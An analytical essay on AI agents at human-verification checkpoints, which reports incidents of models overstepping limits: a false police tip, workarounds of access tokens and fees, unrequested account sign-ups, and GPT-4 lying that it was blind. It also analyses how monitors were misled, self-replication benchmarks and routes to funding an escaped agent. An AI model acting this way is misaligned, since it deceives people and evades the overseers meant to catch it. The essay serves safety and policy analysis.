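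Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in these replays frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often realised it might be in a safety test.

### Forms, fees and access tokens

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of incident from the company's own evaluations and everyday use of Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the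 real-world impact as minimal and considered these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents.

Unlike a CAPTCHA, the restrictions on data required an access token or a fee. These test whether a visitor has permission or has paid, which is closer to what the site's owner cares about than whether the visitor is human. Claude worked around them anyway. A more relevant test does not help much if the barrier is easy to avoid. Claude also worked around limits that Anthropic itself had placed on the fetching tool, so the habit isn't confined to barriers set up by outsiders.

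According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved killing and used the Philadelphia police tip form there to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

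Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These rules would have kept it away from many of the places where sites usually put checkpoints, but they did not forbid submitting a form. Police also have good reason to keep a tip form easy to use, since each extra step may put off a real witness.

The form's checks, if it had any, did not prevent the submission. The police system later flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. This was another check on content, and it prevented a false lead in a homicide case.

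The spam flag did not alert Anthropic, however. The tip was dated July 18, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". During that time the police had a suspicious message and did not know who wrote it, although Anthropic had a record of the model writing it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

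## Whether friction from third parties should count as a safety layer

Outside checks delayed Claude Mythos 5 for hours on its way to PyPI, and GitHub's restrictions indirectly led AISI to notice what its agent was doing. Nobody had planned either effect. A developer could still take such friction into account when estimating how much harm its agents might do.

Safety engineers combine several defences so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful with probability $a$, the developer's own controls miss the attempt with probability $m$, and outside checks then let the agent through with probability $q$. The risk is

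$$R = a\,m\,q.$$

A developer that gives outside checks no credit sets $q$ to 1. A developer that sets it lower assumes that websites it doesn't run will sometimes stop an agent after the developer's own controls have failed.

### Checks that fail for other reasons

A second defence adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the first. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer in the July incidents, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Once somebody had left the internet connection open, little protection remained except the model's own restraint and third parties' checks. Email providers still asked for phone numbers because their checks didn't depend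 on how the test environment was configured.

A monitor can also be misled by the model it watches. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because, like the model, they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. An email provider never sees the reasoning, so it can't be misled by it.

The independence of websites' checks from the developer's controls holds well against mistakes but less well against ability, since an agent skilled enough to evade a monitor is probably also good at getting past those checks. Suppose half of all harmful attempts come from weak agents and half from strong ones. The developer's controls miss 1 percent of the weak agents' attempts and 9 percent of the strong agents', while websites' checks miss 10 percent and 90 percent. The averages are 5 percent and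 50 percent, so if the two defences were independent, 2.5 percent of attempts would succeed. The correct figure is 4.1 percent, because most attempts that get past the developer's controls come from strong agents, which websites' checks rarely stop.

Some agents have no developer watching them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. The report, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. If the person running such an agent is malicious or has lost control of it, third-party checks are among the few obstacles left.

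*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the extreme case, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and places it "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". No single party could switch off all the copies, but they would still need hardware, and someone would have to pay for it. Cloud companies and payment firms control access to hardware and payments, so their checks matter more than a CAPTCHA on a web forum.

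Anthropic has some evidence that a model's own restraint is weak after it has escaped to an outside server. In tests for Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, Claude Opus 4 tried to copy itself to such a server only in unusual scenarios. But when it was already running on one with altered instructions, it was very likely to keep pursuing the goals in those instructions and seemed unlikely to shut itself down or report its escape.

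### RepliBench and the identity check

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet and keep the copies running. Its 20 tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing "know-your-customer" checks, in which financial companies verify a new client's identity.

The UK AI Security Institute has tracked how well models do on 11 of these tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. In the third quarter of 2025, the top models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping their access.

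These scores overstate how close the models were to surviving on their own. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require success at several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, it would have about a 13 percent chance of passing all four. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

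Two overviews describe identity checks as a remaining obstacle for AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists them alongside lasting deployments and realistic security measures, and warns that models could overcome all of these obstacles within a few generations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but had particular trouble with identity verification. This is compatible with the high scores for obtaining money and computing power, because each score covers a group of tasks that can include one hard task among easier ones.

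The 2026 incidents come closest to a later test. Mythos 5 never got past the phone check because it had no money, but in AISI's tests it opened GitHub accounts despite the site's bot detection. Neither case involved a bank's identity check, so they provide little evidence about whether current models can pass one.

One objection to counting friction as a safety layer is that it weakens as models improve. Defenders can reply that some checks, such as phone verification, depend on resources rather than skill, so a smarter model doesn't automatically pass them. But users are starting to give agents budgets, so ordinary commercial use may weaken these checks even if models don't improve.

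### When one permissive site is enough

A check that stops most agents at one site may stop few of them overall, because they can try another site. As an illustration, suppose there are 20 interchangeable sites, and each independently admits an agent with probability 10 percent. The probability that at least one admits it is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

This is the retry formula with sites in place of tries. To bring the probability that at least one site admits the agent down to 10 percent, each site would have to admit it only about 0.5 percent of the time.

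The calculation assumes that all the sites are equally strict, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. If 18 sites turn every agent away and two admit everyone, the average admission rate is still 10 percent, but an agent that tries them all is certain to get in. Shared suppliers reduce the agent's chance of getting in somewhere. If all 20 sites use the same supplier's check and it always gives the same result, that chance falls to 10 percent, though an agent that passes can enter all 20.

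Adding independent checks lowers an agent's chance of success if it must pass all of them, but raises it if passing any one is enough. Most plans involve both, with several required steps and several possible sites for each. Suppose an agent needs an email address, a means of payment, a rented server and an account on its target site, and has a 10 percent chance of passing each check. If there is only one possible site for each step, it gets everything it needs once in 10,000 attempts. If it can try 20 sites for each, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If only three companies rent out suitable servers and the other steps still have 20 options each, it succeeds 18 percent of the time.

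A strict check does the most good where an agent has no alternative. In the PyPI incident, the email providers were interchangeable, so after several turned the model away, it got an address from another. PyPI had no substitute because the plan depended on that index, so a stronger check there would have been more useful than one at any single email provider.

Payment is another possible checkpoint, because banks must verify their customers' identities, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could avoid it by using cryptocurrency. Whoever holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, even without a verified identity, and a growing number of businesses accept cryptocurrency for AI models and computing power. The agent would still have to obtain the money. In February 2026, Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an escaped Claude Opus 4.6 would shut down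 because it ran out of funds or hit technical errors, even if nobody was trying to stop it.

### What a delay is worth

An agent that eventually finds a permissive site has still spent time looking for it, and during that time somebody may notice. Suppose review catches a misbehaving agent after $T$ hours on average, and is equally likely to catch it in any hour, however long the agent has already been running. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. The probability that review catches the agent during a delay of $D$ hours is

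$$P = 1-e^{-D/T}.$$

For example, if review takes 24 hours on average, a 12-hour delay gives a 39 percent chance of catching the agent. Without review, the chance is zero however long the delay.

If each of the 20 sites takes an hour to try, the agent has a 66 percent chance of getting in before review catches it, compared with 88 percent without review.

The value of a delay depends heavily on how fast the review is. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the agent would cause harm two hours after it starts to misbehave, and a checkpoint postpones the harm by 12 hours.

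| Average time until review catches the agent | Caught before the harm, no checkpoint (%) | Caught before the harm, 12-hour delay (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 28 | 90 | 62 |
| 24 hours | 8 | 44 | 36 |
| 3 days | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 7 months | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay helps little when a developer's monitoring is very slow, or when it is so fast that the delay is hardly needed. Slow monitoring is realistic. In the AISI case, unsanctioned activity went on for about three days before an alert exposed it. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in about seven months earlier, in January.

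Even these figures can overstate the benefit of delay, because they assume that someone may look while the agent is still working. When a developer only reviews finished transcripts, as Anthropic did for most evaluations, a delay during the run gives reviewers no extra chance to intervene. The formula also leaves out any harm from waiting, but Mythos 5's delay led to more misconduct.

Friction can also create much longer delays. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders foresee a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. The institute is describing safeguards on AI models, but identity checks may have had a similar effect. If they kept self-sustaining agents impractical for a few years, governments and companies had those years to prepare. As with the 12-hour delay, the benefit depends on whether anyone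 uses the time.

### Sites that never agreed to it

Sites that use human-verification checks pay supplier fees, lose some customers and get complaints from people they wrongly turn away. They accept this to reduce their own losses from spam and fraud, and they set the strictness of the checks accordingly. An email provider loses very little when an agent opens one account, even if the agent then uses the address to attack someone else. The provider has no commercial reason to adopt a stricter check to protect that person, so the protection will tend to be weaker than an AI developer would want.

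This friction may also disappear. If agents start to bring in business, a shop has a reason to let more of them through, and it won't consult AI developers first.

The checks exist anyway, so a developer can take them into account without burdening websites, as long as it doesn't change its behaviour as a result. If it releases less well-controlled agents because it expects websites to catch the bad ones, those websites must deal with more bad agents. In the GitHub case, a user and a maintainer had to stop an agent that was part of somebody else's test.

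Another reply is to hold developers or operators liable for harm done by agents that get through. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each registered agent have a legally responsible person. That person could be liable for anything done by copies the agent makes without registering them, and registered agents could be required to report unregistered ones they encounter. Liability would give the responsible person a reason to prevent harm, but it helps a website only if somebody can trace the agent to its source, which is difficult after an anonymous sign-up attempt.

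Relying on outside checks can also become an excuse for weaker controls. Suppose a developer is willing to let 1 in 100 harmful attempts succeed. If it gives outside checks no credit, its own controls can miss at most 1 percent of attempts. If it believes outside checks will stop half of the attempts its controls miss, it can let those controls miss 2 percent. If a new model then passes nearly every outside check, nearly 2 in 100 attempts will succeed. The developer will have exceeded its limit without changing its controls, and it may not find out until there is an incident.

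Every layer of defence creates this temptation, but people still count sprinklers when they assess a building's fire safety. Friction from third parties is a harder case because the developer can't inspect it, repair it or insist that it stay in place, whereas a company that owns its sprinklers can at least test them.

### Outside friction in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports describe "pathways" by which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and rate the factors that make each pathway less likely as strong, moderate or weak. One pathway is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights (the numbers that define it) to an outside server and then supports itself there.

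In 2025, Anthropic rated the high odds of detecting an escape by Claude Opus 4 as a strong factor in favor of safety, partly because the escaped model would struggle to deal with its computing provider and sources of money without arousing suspicion. Its other reasons were that the model would probably reveal its plans in its reasoning, that it would fail visibly more often than it succeeded, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch a failed attempt. Anthropic's explanation gives no figure for how often a cloud company would notice such a customer.

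The next two reports cover the same pathway but omit the point about suspicious providers. The first, from February 2026, is on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April, is on Claude Mythos Preview. The table compares the ratings.

| Factor making self-exfiltration less of a risk | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of an attempt | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
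| Limited ability to fund and run itself | Moderate | Weak | Not listed |
| Security around the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Little inclination to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Limited harm if it succeeded | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Suspicion from outside providers | Part of "detection" | Not listed | Not listed |

The omission may reflect a deliberate judgement that outsiders would no longer notice, or it may only be an editing change. Anthropic still wrote in April that running a self-sufficient operation undetected was probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits, which allows for outside obstacles playing some part. But every factor it lists for this pathway now concerns either the model itself or Anthropic's own controls.

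The August 2026 report seems to take the same approach. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of it, describes a four-step argument about reversible harms from internal use. A misbehaving model would probably make several attempts, many would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm. The summary doesn't mention outside checks, but it condenses 186 pages and could easily have left out a minor point.

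Not counting third-party friction as a safety layer is the more cautious choice, and the falling ratings support it. The detection rating dropped from strong to weak in well under a year, even though Anthropic considered its monitoring better in April than in February. If a developer must keep lowering its confidence in controls it can test and improve, it has less reason to trust controls that belong to someone else.

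However, the reports' pathways mostly concern models used inside large organisations, while the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in a test environment that an outside partner had built. Anthropic later said such third-party evaluations were the main thing its security work had missed. Outside checks are most likely to matter in settings like this one, which a developer has not thought to include in its risk report.

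### Relying on friction, welcoming it and measuring it

A developer relies on third-party friction if it would act differently without that friction, such as by postponing a release or adding a monitor. This reliance could be reasonable only if the check is at a step with no easy alternative, the developer has recently tested its current model against that kind of check, and someone is ready to act on any delay. A cloud company's verification of every customer renting large amounts of computing power might qualify. The checks on ordinary sign-up pages don't, because those pages have too many substitutes and the best models are improving too quickly.

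A developer can treat friction as a bonus without doing any of this. It sets $q$ to 1, designs its controls as if every website would admit its agents, and counts any block as extra protection. It then can't use friction to justify weak controls, and the approach remains safe if websites suddenly change their checks.

Measuring friction from third parties is useful even to a developer that gives it no credit in a safety argument. Outside checks may partly explain a low number of incidents, and a developer that never measures their effect can mistake the low number for good behaviour by its models. If the checks then weaken, incidents will rise even though the models are no worse.

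Developers are well placed to do this because they can keep the full transcripts. They could count how often their agents meet a checkpoint when nobody asked them to open an account, and record whether each agent stopped, got through or went to another site. They could also test new models on replicas of common checks, to avoid burdening real sites. Anthropic has already searched transcripts on the necessary scale. Its broader search for incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million for Claude to review. A similar search could easily include failed attempts to register an account.

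An unrequested sign-up attempt could also trigger an immediate review. Anthropic now has a similar alarm in its internal cyber evaluations, where a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Under the formula for delays, if a sign-up alarm led to a review within 10 minutes on average, a checkpoint that delayed the agent for one hour would give a 99.8 percent chance of catching it in that time. The website would not have to block the agent or identify it as an AI.

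## Whether an agent should decline to pass a checkpoint

A developer that doesn't want to rely on websites to stop its agents can train them to stop at human-verification checkpoints, even when they could easily solve the puzzle. But this could keep a user from getting a ticket she asked an agent to book, and she may have a good reason for not solving the puzzle herself.

An agent can decline to pass a checkpoint only if it can see the checkpoint. It can leave a picture grid unsolved, but a passive check scores its browser without asking it to do anything. The developer makes the comparable decision for passive checks, by disguising the agent's browser or leaving it recognisable.

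### Four rules and three cases

A developer could reasonably choose any of these rules:

1. **Always decline.** The agent never attempts a human-verification step, and it reports that it could not finish.
2. **Hand over.** The agent stops so that its user can complete the step, and then carries on.
3. **Pass on request.** The agent completes the step if the user has asked for the task and could rightly do the same thing by hand, in the same quantity.
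4. **Pass unless harmful.** The agent completes the step by default and refuses only if the task looks harmful.

The rules give different results for a blind user booking one ticket, an agent opening 500 accounts, and an agent working with no user present.

| Rule | Blind user, one ticket | 500 accounts | No user present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | No ticket | Stops at the first account | Stops |
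| Hand over | The user gets a puzzle she can't see | The user must solve 500 puzzles | Waits for a person |
| Pass on request | Ticket booked | Stops, if the agent knows the site's limit | Depends on what counts as a request |
| Pass unless harmful | Ticket booked | Depends on the agent's guess about the purpose | Continues unless the agent recognises harm |

Suppose an agent is booking a ticket for a blind user and a picture grid appears at checkout. If the agent hands the grid to her, it gives her the one part of the task she can't do. An audio version, if there is one, may not help her much. If the agent solves the grid, it is hard to see who is harmed, since the site sells one ticket to a real customer.

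If the 500 accounts are with an email provider that allows one account per person, handing the puzzles to the user works rather well. At Cloudflare's estimate of 32 seconds per puzzle, the user would need nearly four and a half hours to solve them all, so the puzzles still slow down bulk sign-ups, and the agent doesn't have to work out what the accounts are for.

Pass-on-request should also stop the agent from opening the 500 accounts, because the user would not be entitled to open them by hand. However, a user can ask for one account in each of 500 separate conversations, and each request looks like an ordinary errand. Only the developer can count the requests. The harm-based rule is weaker still, because opening an account harms nobody and the agent has to guess what will happen next. A spammer might want 500 accounts, but so might a school with 500 pupils. The school can ask the provider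 to set them up, so a refusal does it little harm.

"No user present" can describe an overnight job whose owner is asleep, or an agent like Claude Mythos 5, which tried to open a PyPI account that nobody had asked for. Declining would delay the overnight job by a few hours, and it would have stopped the PyPI plan at the registration page or earlier. The harm-based rule would probably not have stopped that plan, because the model believed its target was a simulation. Hardly any sign-up is harmful in itself, so a rule triggered by visible harm tends to apply only after the agent has passed the checkpoint.

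Under a pass-on-request rule, it is unclear whether an instruction given in the evening covers a checkpoint the agent meets at four in the morning. Mythos 5 could easily have decided that its hacking exercise included the sign-up. Having the agent ask when it reaches the checkpoint removes this ambiguity. Asking at that point probably also helps because Anthropic's reminder about the scope of the task lost more than half its effect within three turns.

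### What the site has refused, and what a user can delegate

The simplest argument for declining is that the site's owner has asked for a person and the agent is not one. This is persuasive when the owner has clearly decided against automation, as a ticket seller does by banning automated buying in its terms. A puzzle alone is weaker evidence, since the owner may have added it to stop spam without thinking about AI assistants. Legal duties aside, a puzzle gives the agent a reason to find out more about what the owner wants.

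AI developers can't easily dismiss the argument and let their agents ignore other sites' checkpoints, because they expect other people's agents to respect the restrictions on their own sites. OpenAI uses puzzles to "help minimize bot activity and spam", according to its *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "utilize automation in account creation" on its platform.

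The usual reply is that an agent acts for a person. Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in agent, takes this argument furthest. In disputes with website owners, it has argued that an assistant following a user's instructions is the user's agent, has the user's permissions, and should not count as a bot. The argument has some merit, since a blind customer already uses software to read the page aloud, and an agent that also clicks for her extends that help.

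But users can delegate only the permissions they have, which don't include automated buying if the seller bans it. Perplexity's argument also assumes that the agent is doing what its user asked. An agent that places an order on its own initiative isn't acting for the user, so the argument fails in the cases where an outside check might help with oversight.

A more practical argument is that agents that stop at CAPTCHAs are not much use. Yaxin Luo, who led the Open CaptchaWorld benchmark, began by building a shopping agent that kept getting stuck at login or checkout. He argued in MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren't just annoying, they're a reality check for AI agents* (2025) that if an agent can't pass CAPTCHAs, "it can't actually be deployed in the real world". He also pointed out that major agent benchmarks filter out pages with CAPTCHAs, so their scores overstate how well agents would cope on the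 open web.

Luo's experience shows that users want agents to get through checkpoints, but not that sites should let them. An agent that hands the puzzle to its user can still finish the purchase, but not while the user is away, which is the main reason many people want an agent.

### The GPT-4 test and the claim to be human

Passing a checkpoint can also involve deceiving someone. The best-known example comes from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could gain resources and keep itself running. According to a summary of the test that Cox quoted in an early report for Vice, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA. The summary ended, "The human then provides the results." Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had thought of the scheme and that the scheme had worked.

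The testers' fuller account, Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic. The testers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with a company that solves them. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, along with a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described each page in text, and was fairly forgiving when a command was unclear.

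The worker opened the account, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher deleted that step and wrote a new one, noting that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker for help and got an answer, but then met a second puzzle.

The worker then asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the model was a robot. No human scripted what the model did next. It reasoned, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," decided to make up an excuse, and claimed the vision impairment. The worker sent the second answer, but the puzzle had already expired. The researcher ended the test there, so the model never logged in.

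The testers supplied the plan and a decisive hint, so the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could get past CAPTCHAs by itself, but much better evidence about its honesty. The model lied to a person who had asked it a direct question. Nobody had suggested the lie, although the false name may have encouraged it to pose as a human. Claiming to be blind could also do harm, because people make allowances for disability and would start to doubt blind people if agents often made this claim.

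Ticking a box is a less clear case than lying to a worker. Tom's Hardware reported that in July 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ticked a box marked "Verify you are human". OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) notes that nobody had independently verified the screenshots or confirmed any harm. If the screenshots are genuine, the agent affirmed something false.

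The charge of deception is weaker when an agent ticks an "I'm not a robot" box than when it tells a person it is human, because arguably nobody reads the box, and the supplier's software judges the browser rather than taking the visitor's word. It is weaker still for a picture grid, where the agent makes no statement and only picks out the buses. The charge still has some force in both cases, because the site wrongly records a human visitor and its owner relies on that result.

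Anthropic's statement of principles for Claude, quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many accounts of human ethics. Under such a standard, it is hard to dismiss a false tick in an "I'm not a robot" box as trivial.

An agent that hands the checkpoint to a human doesn't mislead the site, because a human completes the check. An agent that passes the check on a user's behalf could avoid misleading the site only by disclosing that it is an agent, which requires a way to identify itself openly and a site willing to accept it.

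### Whether a habit of passing would spread

Developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. If finishing often means getting past a CAPTCHA, a model may learn to treat barriers in general as technical problems to solve, even though many reflect somebody's decision. It might then approach a paywall, an access token or its developer's own restrictions the same way.

Anthropic's October 2026 report describes Claude working around both websites' restrictions on data and Anthropic's limits on Claude's fetching tool. This suggests the two habits may be linked, but it doesn't show that one caused the other or that CAPTCHAs contributed to either. A developer could test whether CAPTCHAs have an effect by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for solving CAPTCHAs and the other for stopping at them, and comparing how the copies behave at unrelated barriers.

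Training a model to stop too readily is also a mistake. Agents often meet cookie notices, broken forms and pages that fail to load, and one that gave up at each of them would be useless. The rule has to distinguish these from barriers that someone put up to refuse access, and a human-verification check is one of the easier ones to recognise.

### If only well-behaved agents comply

A spammer won't choose an agent that declines to pass checkpoints. hCaptcha expects some less responsible AI companies to adopt the tactics of firms that supply criminals with tools, and notes that social norms and laws about agents haven't caught up. If one developer's agents stop at checkpoints and a rival's don't, honest users may well switch to the rival. Declining would then inconvenience honest users without reducing spam.

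This is a good objection to declining as a way to protect websites. But declining can also help a developer oversee its own agents, and that use doesn't depend on what other companies do. The PyPI incident showed that even a developer that wants well-behaved agents can need the rule.

Whether the inconvenience is worth it depends on how often agents exceed their instructions. Suppose agents meet 1,000 checkpoints. In 900 cases they are doing legitimate tasks, in 95 they are working for spammers who have chosen agents that never decline, and in 5 an agent that would follow a rule to hand checkpoints to a person has exceeded its instructions. The rule has no effect on the 95. It stops the 5 if the person who receives the request notices that something is wrong, but it also interrupts the 900. At 32 seconds each, those interruptions take 8 hours of people's time, or 96 minutes for each agent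 stopped. That is worthwhile if the agent was about to publish malicious software, but not if it was about to sign up for a newsletter.

No one knows how often agents that meet a checkpoint have a legitimate reason to pass it, and the proportion surely differs between settings. An agent testing its hacking skills has hardly any legitimate reason to open an account on a public website, so a rule that it must always decline would block almost no legitimate work. A shopping assistant, however, regularly meets checkpoints while doing legitimate work.

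### What developers' documents say

OpenAI tells developers who build agents on its models that "solving CAPTCHA challenges" needs the user's confirmation each time, immediately before the agent acts. Approval at the start of a task is not enough, but once the user confirms, the agent may solve the puzzle itself. OpenAI is stricter about "bypassing browser or website safety barriers", such as security warnings and paywalls, which the agent must hand over to the user entirely. A user can approve "passing age verification" in advance.

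OpenAI's CAPTCHA rule has barely changed. OpenAI described its first computer-using agent as asking before "responding to CAPTCHA forms", and the June 2026 edition of its developer guidance, *Computer use*, has the same wording on CAPTCHAs as the current edition.

Confirmation works well when no user is present, because nobody answers and the agent has to wait. It is less effective against bulk sign-ups. If each confirmation takes 2 seconds, a user can approve 500 puzzles in about 17 minutes, while solving them would take more than four hours. Confirmation also involves only the user, who can confirm that she wants the ticket but can't consent on behalf of the seller.

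OpenAI's own product is more cautious than its advice to developers. ChatGPT can run errands in a remote browser, but if a site presents a CAPTCHA, "the task may stop", according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can then return the page so the user can see what happened. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a fuller hand-over for logins in the discontinued ChatGPT agent. The user took control of the agent's browser, the system stopped taking screenshots while the user typed, and the agent then tried to continue from where it had paused.

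In *Computer use*, Google offers developers sample instructions for its models. Under these instructions, a model "MUST NEVER attempt to solve or bypass" CAPTCHAs and other human-verification checks, "even if you are capable", but must also "ask the user to confirm before performing these actions". The two rules conflict if the user says yes. Google may have meant that the user should complete the check, but elsewhere in the sample Google also tells the model to ask for "confirmation to proceed" with prohibited actions, which suggests that a yes lifts the ban. Different models, or the same model on different days, could reasonably interpret the instructions either way.

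The sample binds an agent only if a developer adopts it. Google's built-in safety categories, which can trigger a request for confirmation, cover creating accounts and accepting legal terms but not human verification. The account category may be more useful for oversight than a human-verification category would be, because it applies even to sign-up pages that have no puzzle. An agent that registers an account without being asked has overstepped its instructions whether or not the site checks for humans. However, developers can switch off some of these categories.

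Anthropic has the clearest rule for handing a checkpoint over to the user. When its programming tool Claude Code is working in the user's Chrome browser and meets a login page or CAPTCHA, Claude "pauses and asks you to handle it manually". The user can easily take over because the browser window is open on their own screen, but a blind user is left with the same puzzle they would have faced without Claude.

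The company's usage policy governs customers' conduct, whichever tool they use. It prohibits actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", and its examples of deceptive practices include "bots that claim to be human". The policy's universal standards don't mention CAPTCHAs. Someone who had Claude solve them on a site that bans automation would seem to break the rule against circumvention. It is less clear whether having Claude solve a CAPTCHA to buy one ticket for a blind customer would break the rule on a site with no such ban, since that depends on whether the CAPTCHA counts as a guardrail against her.

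### What agents did when hCaptcha asked

Written rules matter only if agents follow them. For hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the company's threat analysts asked five agents to carry out 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers, and impersonating a customer to a support desk. The agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, Google's Gemini Computer Use, Manus AI and Perplexity's Comet.

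hCaptcha counted 89 cases after leaving out scenarios that didn't apply to a given agent. The agents completed the task in 81 of them, or 91 percent. It recorded only two refusals, both by Comet. When an agent failed, it was usually because its software lacked some feature. Some agents also went beyond the request. Comet, for example, attacked a site's database.

hCaptcha sells a product that detects browser agents, and the report ends by recommending it. The company chose the scenarios and judged the results, and its figures don't fully add up. It lists Claude as completing all 18 of its cases, but also as falling short in three of them because of a missing feature. Some of the tasks were also fairly mild, such as trying a run of possible coupon codes. Even so, two refusals in 89 cases is so low that moderate errors in the counting would not change the picture much.

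hCaptcha's test bears only indirectly on checkpoints, because it measured whether agents refuse abusive tasks and not whether they decline CAPTCHAs, although hCaptcha recommends that developers make agents refuse CAPTCHAs "outright". Roundtable had found that many agents would not attempt hCaptcha's puzzles. An agent may therefore refuse a puzzle and still reset a stranger's password, perhaps because a picture grid is easier to recognise than a bad purpose. If so, a rule about checkpoints is more practical than letting agents pass them unless doing so would be harmful, which relies on judgement that the tested agents lacked. The products have changed a good deal since October 2025, and newer models may judge better.

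Refusals by browser agents have generally been unreliable. OpenAI advises developers to enforce confirmation in their own software, and warns that instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them". A browser tool could recognise a common puzzle and block the agent's clicks until a person responds, regardless of the model's decision. The block would only apply to actions taken through that tool. An agent that can also write and run its own programs may reach the site another way, so the developer would also have to restrict its network access.

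Handing the checkpoint to the user is the best default of the four rules. It keeps the claim to be human true, preserves most of the difficulty of bulk abuse, and doesn't require the agent to guess anyone's purpose. If no user is present, the agent should stop and alert someone, since a request that nobody receives only delays the task.

The blind user needs an exception. An agent could pass a checkpoint for a user who is present, says she can't complete it, and wants a single ordinary transaction on a site that doesn't ban automation. The developer would have no good way to verify the disability, and GPT-4's excuse shows how easily anyone can claim one. But the developer could limit how many times a day each customer uses the exception across all conversations. If the limit were three, someone who lied about being blind would need more than five months to open 500 accounts.

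## What the law says about agents at checkpoints

An agent that gets past a checkpoint on an American website can break four kinds of rule. Each has its own test, and an agent can comply with three rules and still break the fourth.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Prosecutors, and victims with a large enough loss |
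| Section 1201 of the copyright statute (1998) | Getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools for doing so | Anyone the violation injures, and prosecutors if it was wilful and for profit |
| A site's terms of service | Whatever the visitor agreed not to do | The site |
| BOTS Act (2016) | Getting around controls that enforce ticket-buying rules, or reselling tickets obtained that way | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |

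Hacking law and contract law led to different results in an earlier dispute over LinkedIn. A data company, hiQ, copied public profiles although LinkedIn had tried to block its programs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this probably wasn't unauthorised access, because anyone could view the pages without a password. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a CAPTCHA on a page that is open to everyone is a weak basis for a hacking claim. The claim is much stronger if the agent is working behind a login, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

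### How Comet shops on Amazon

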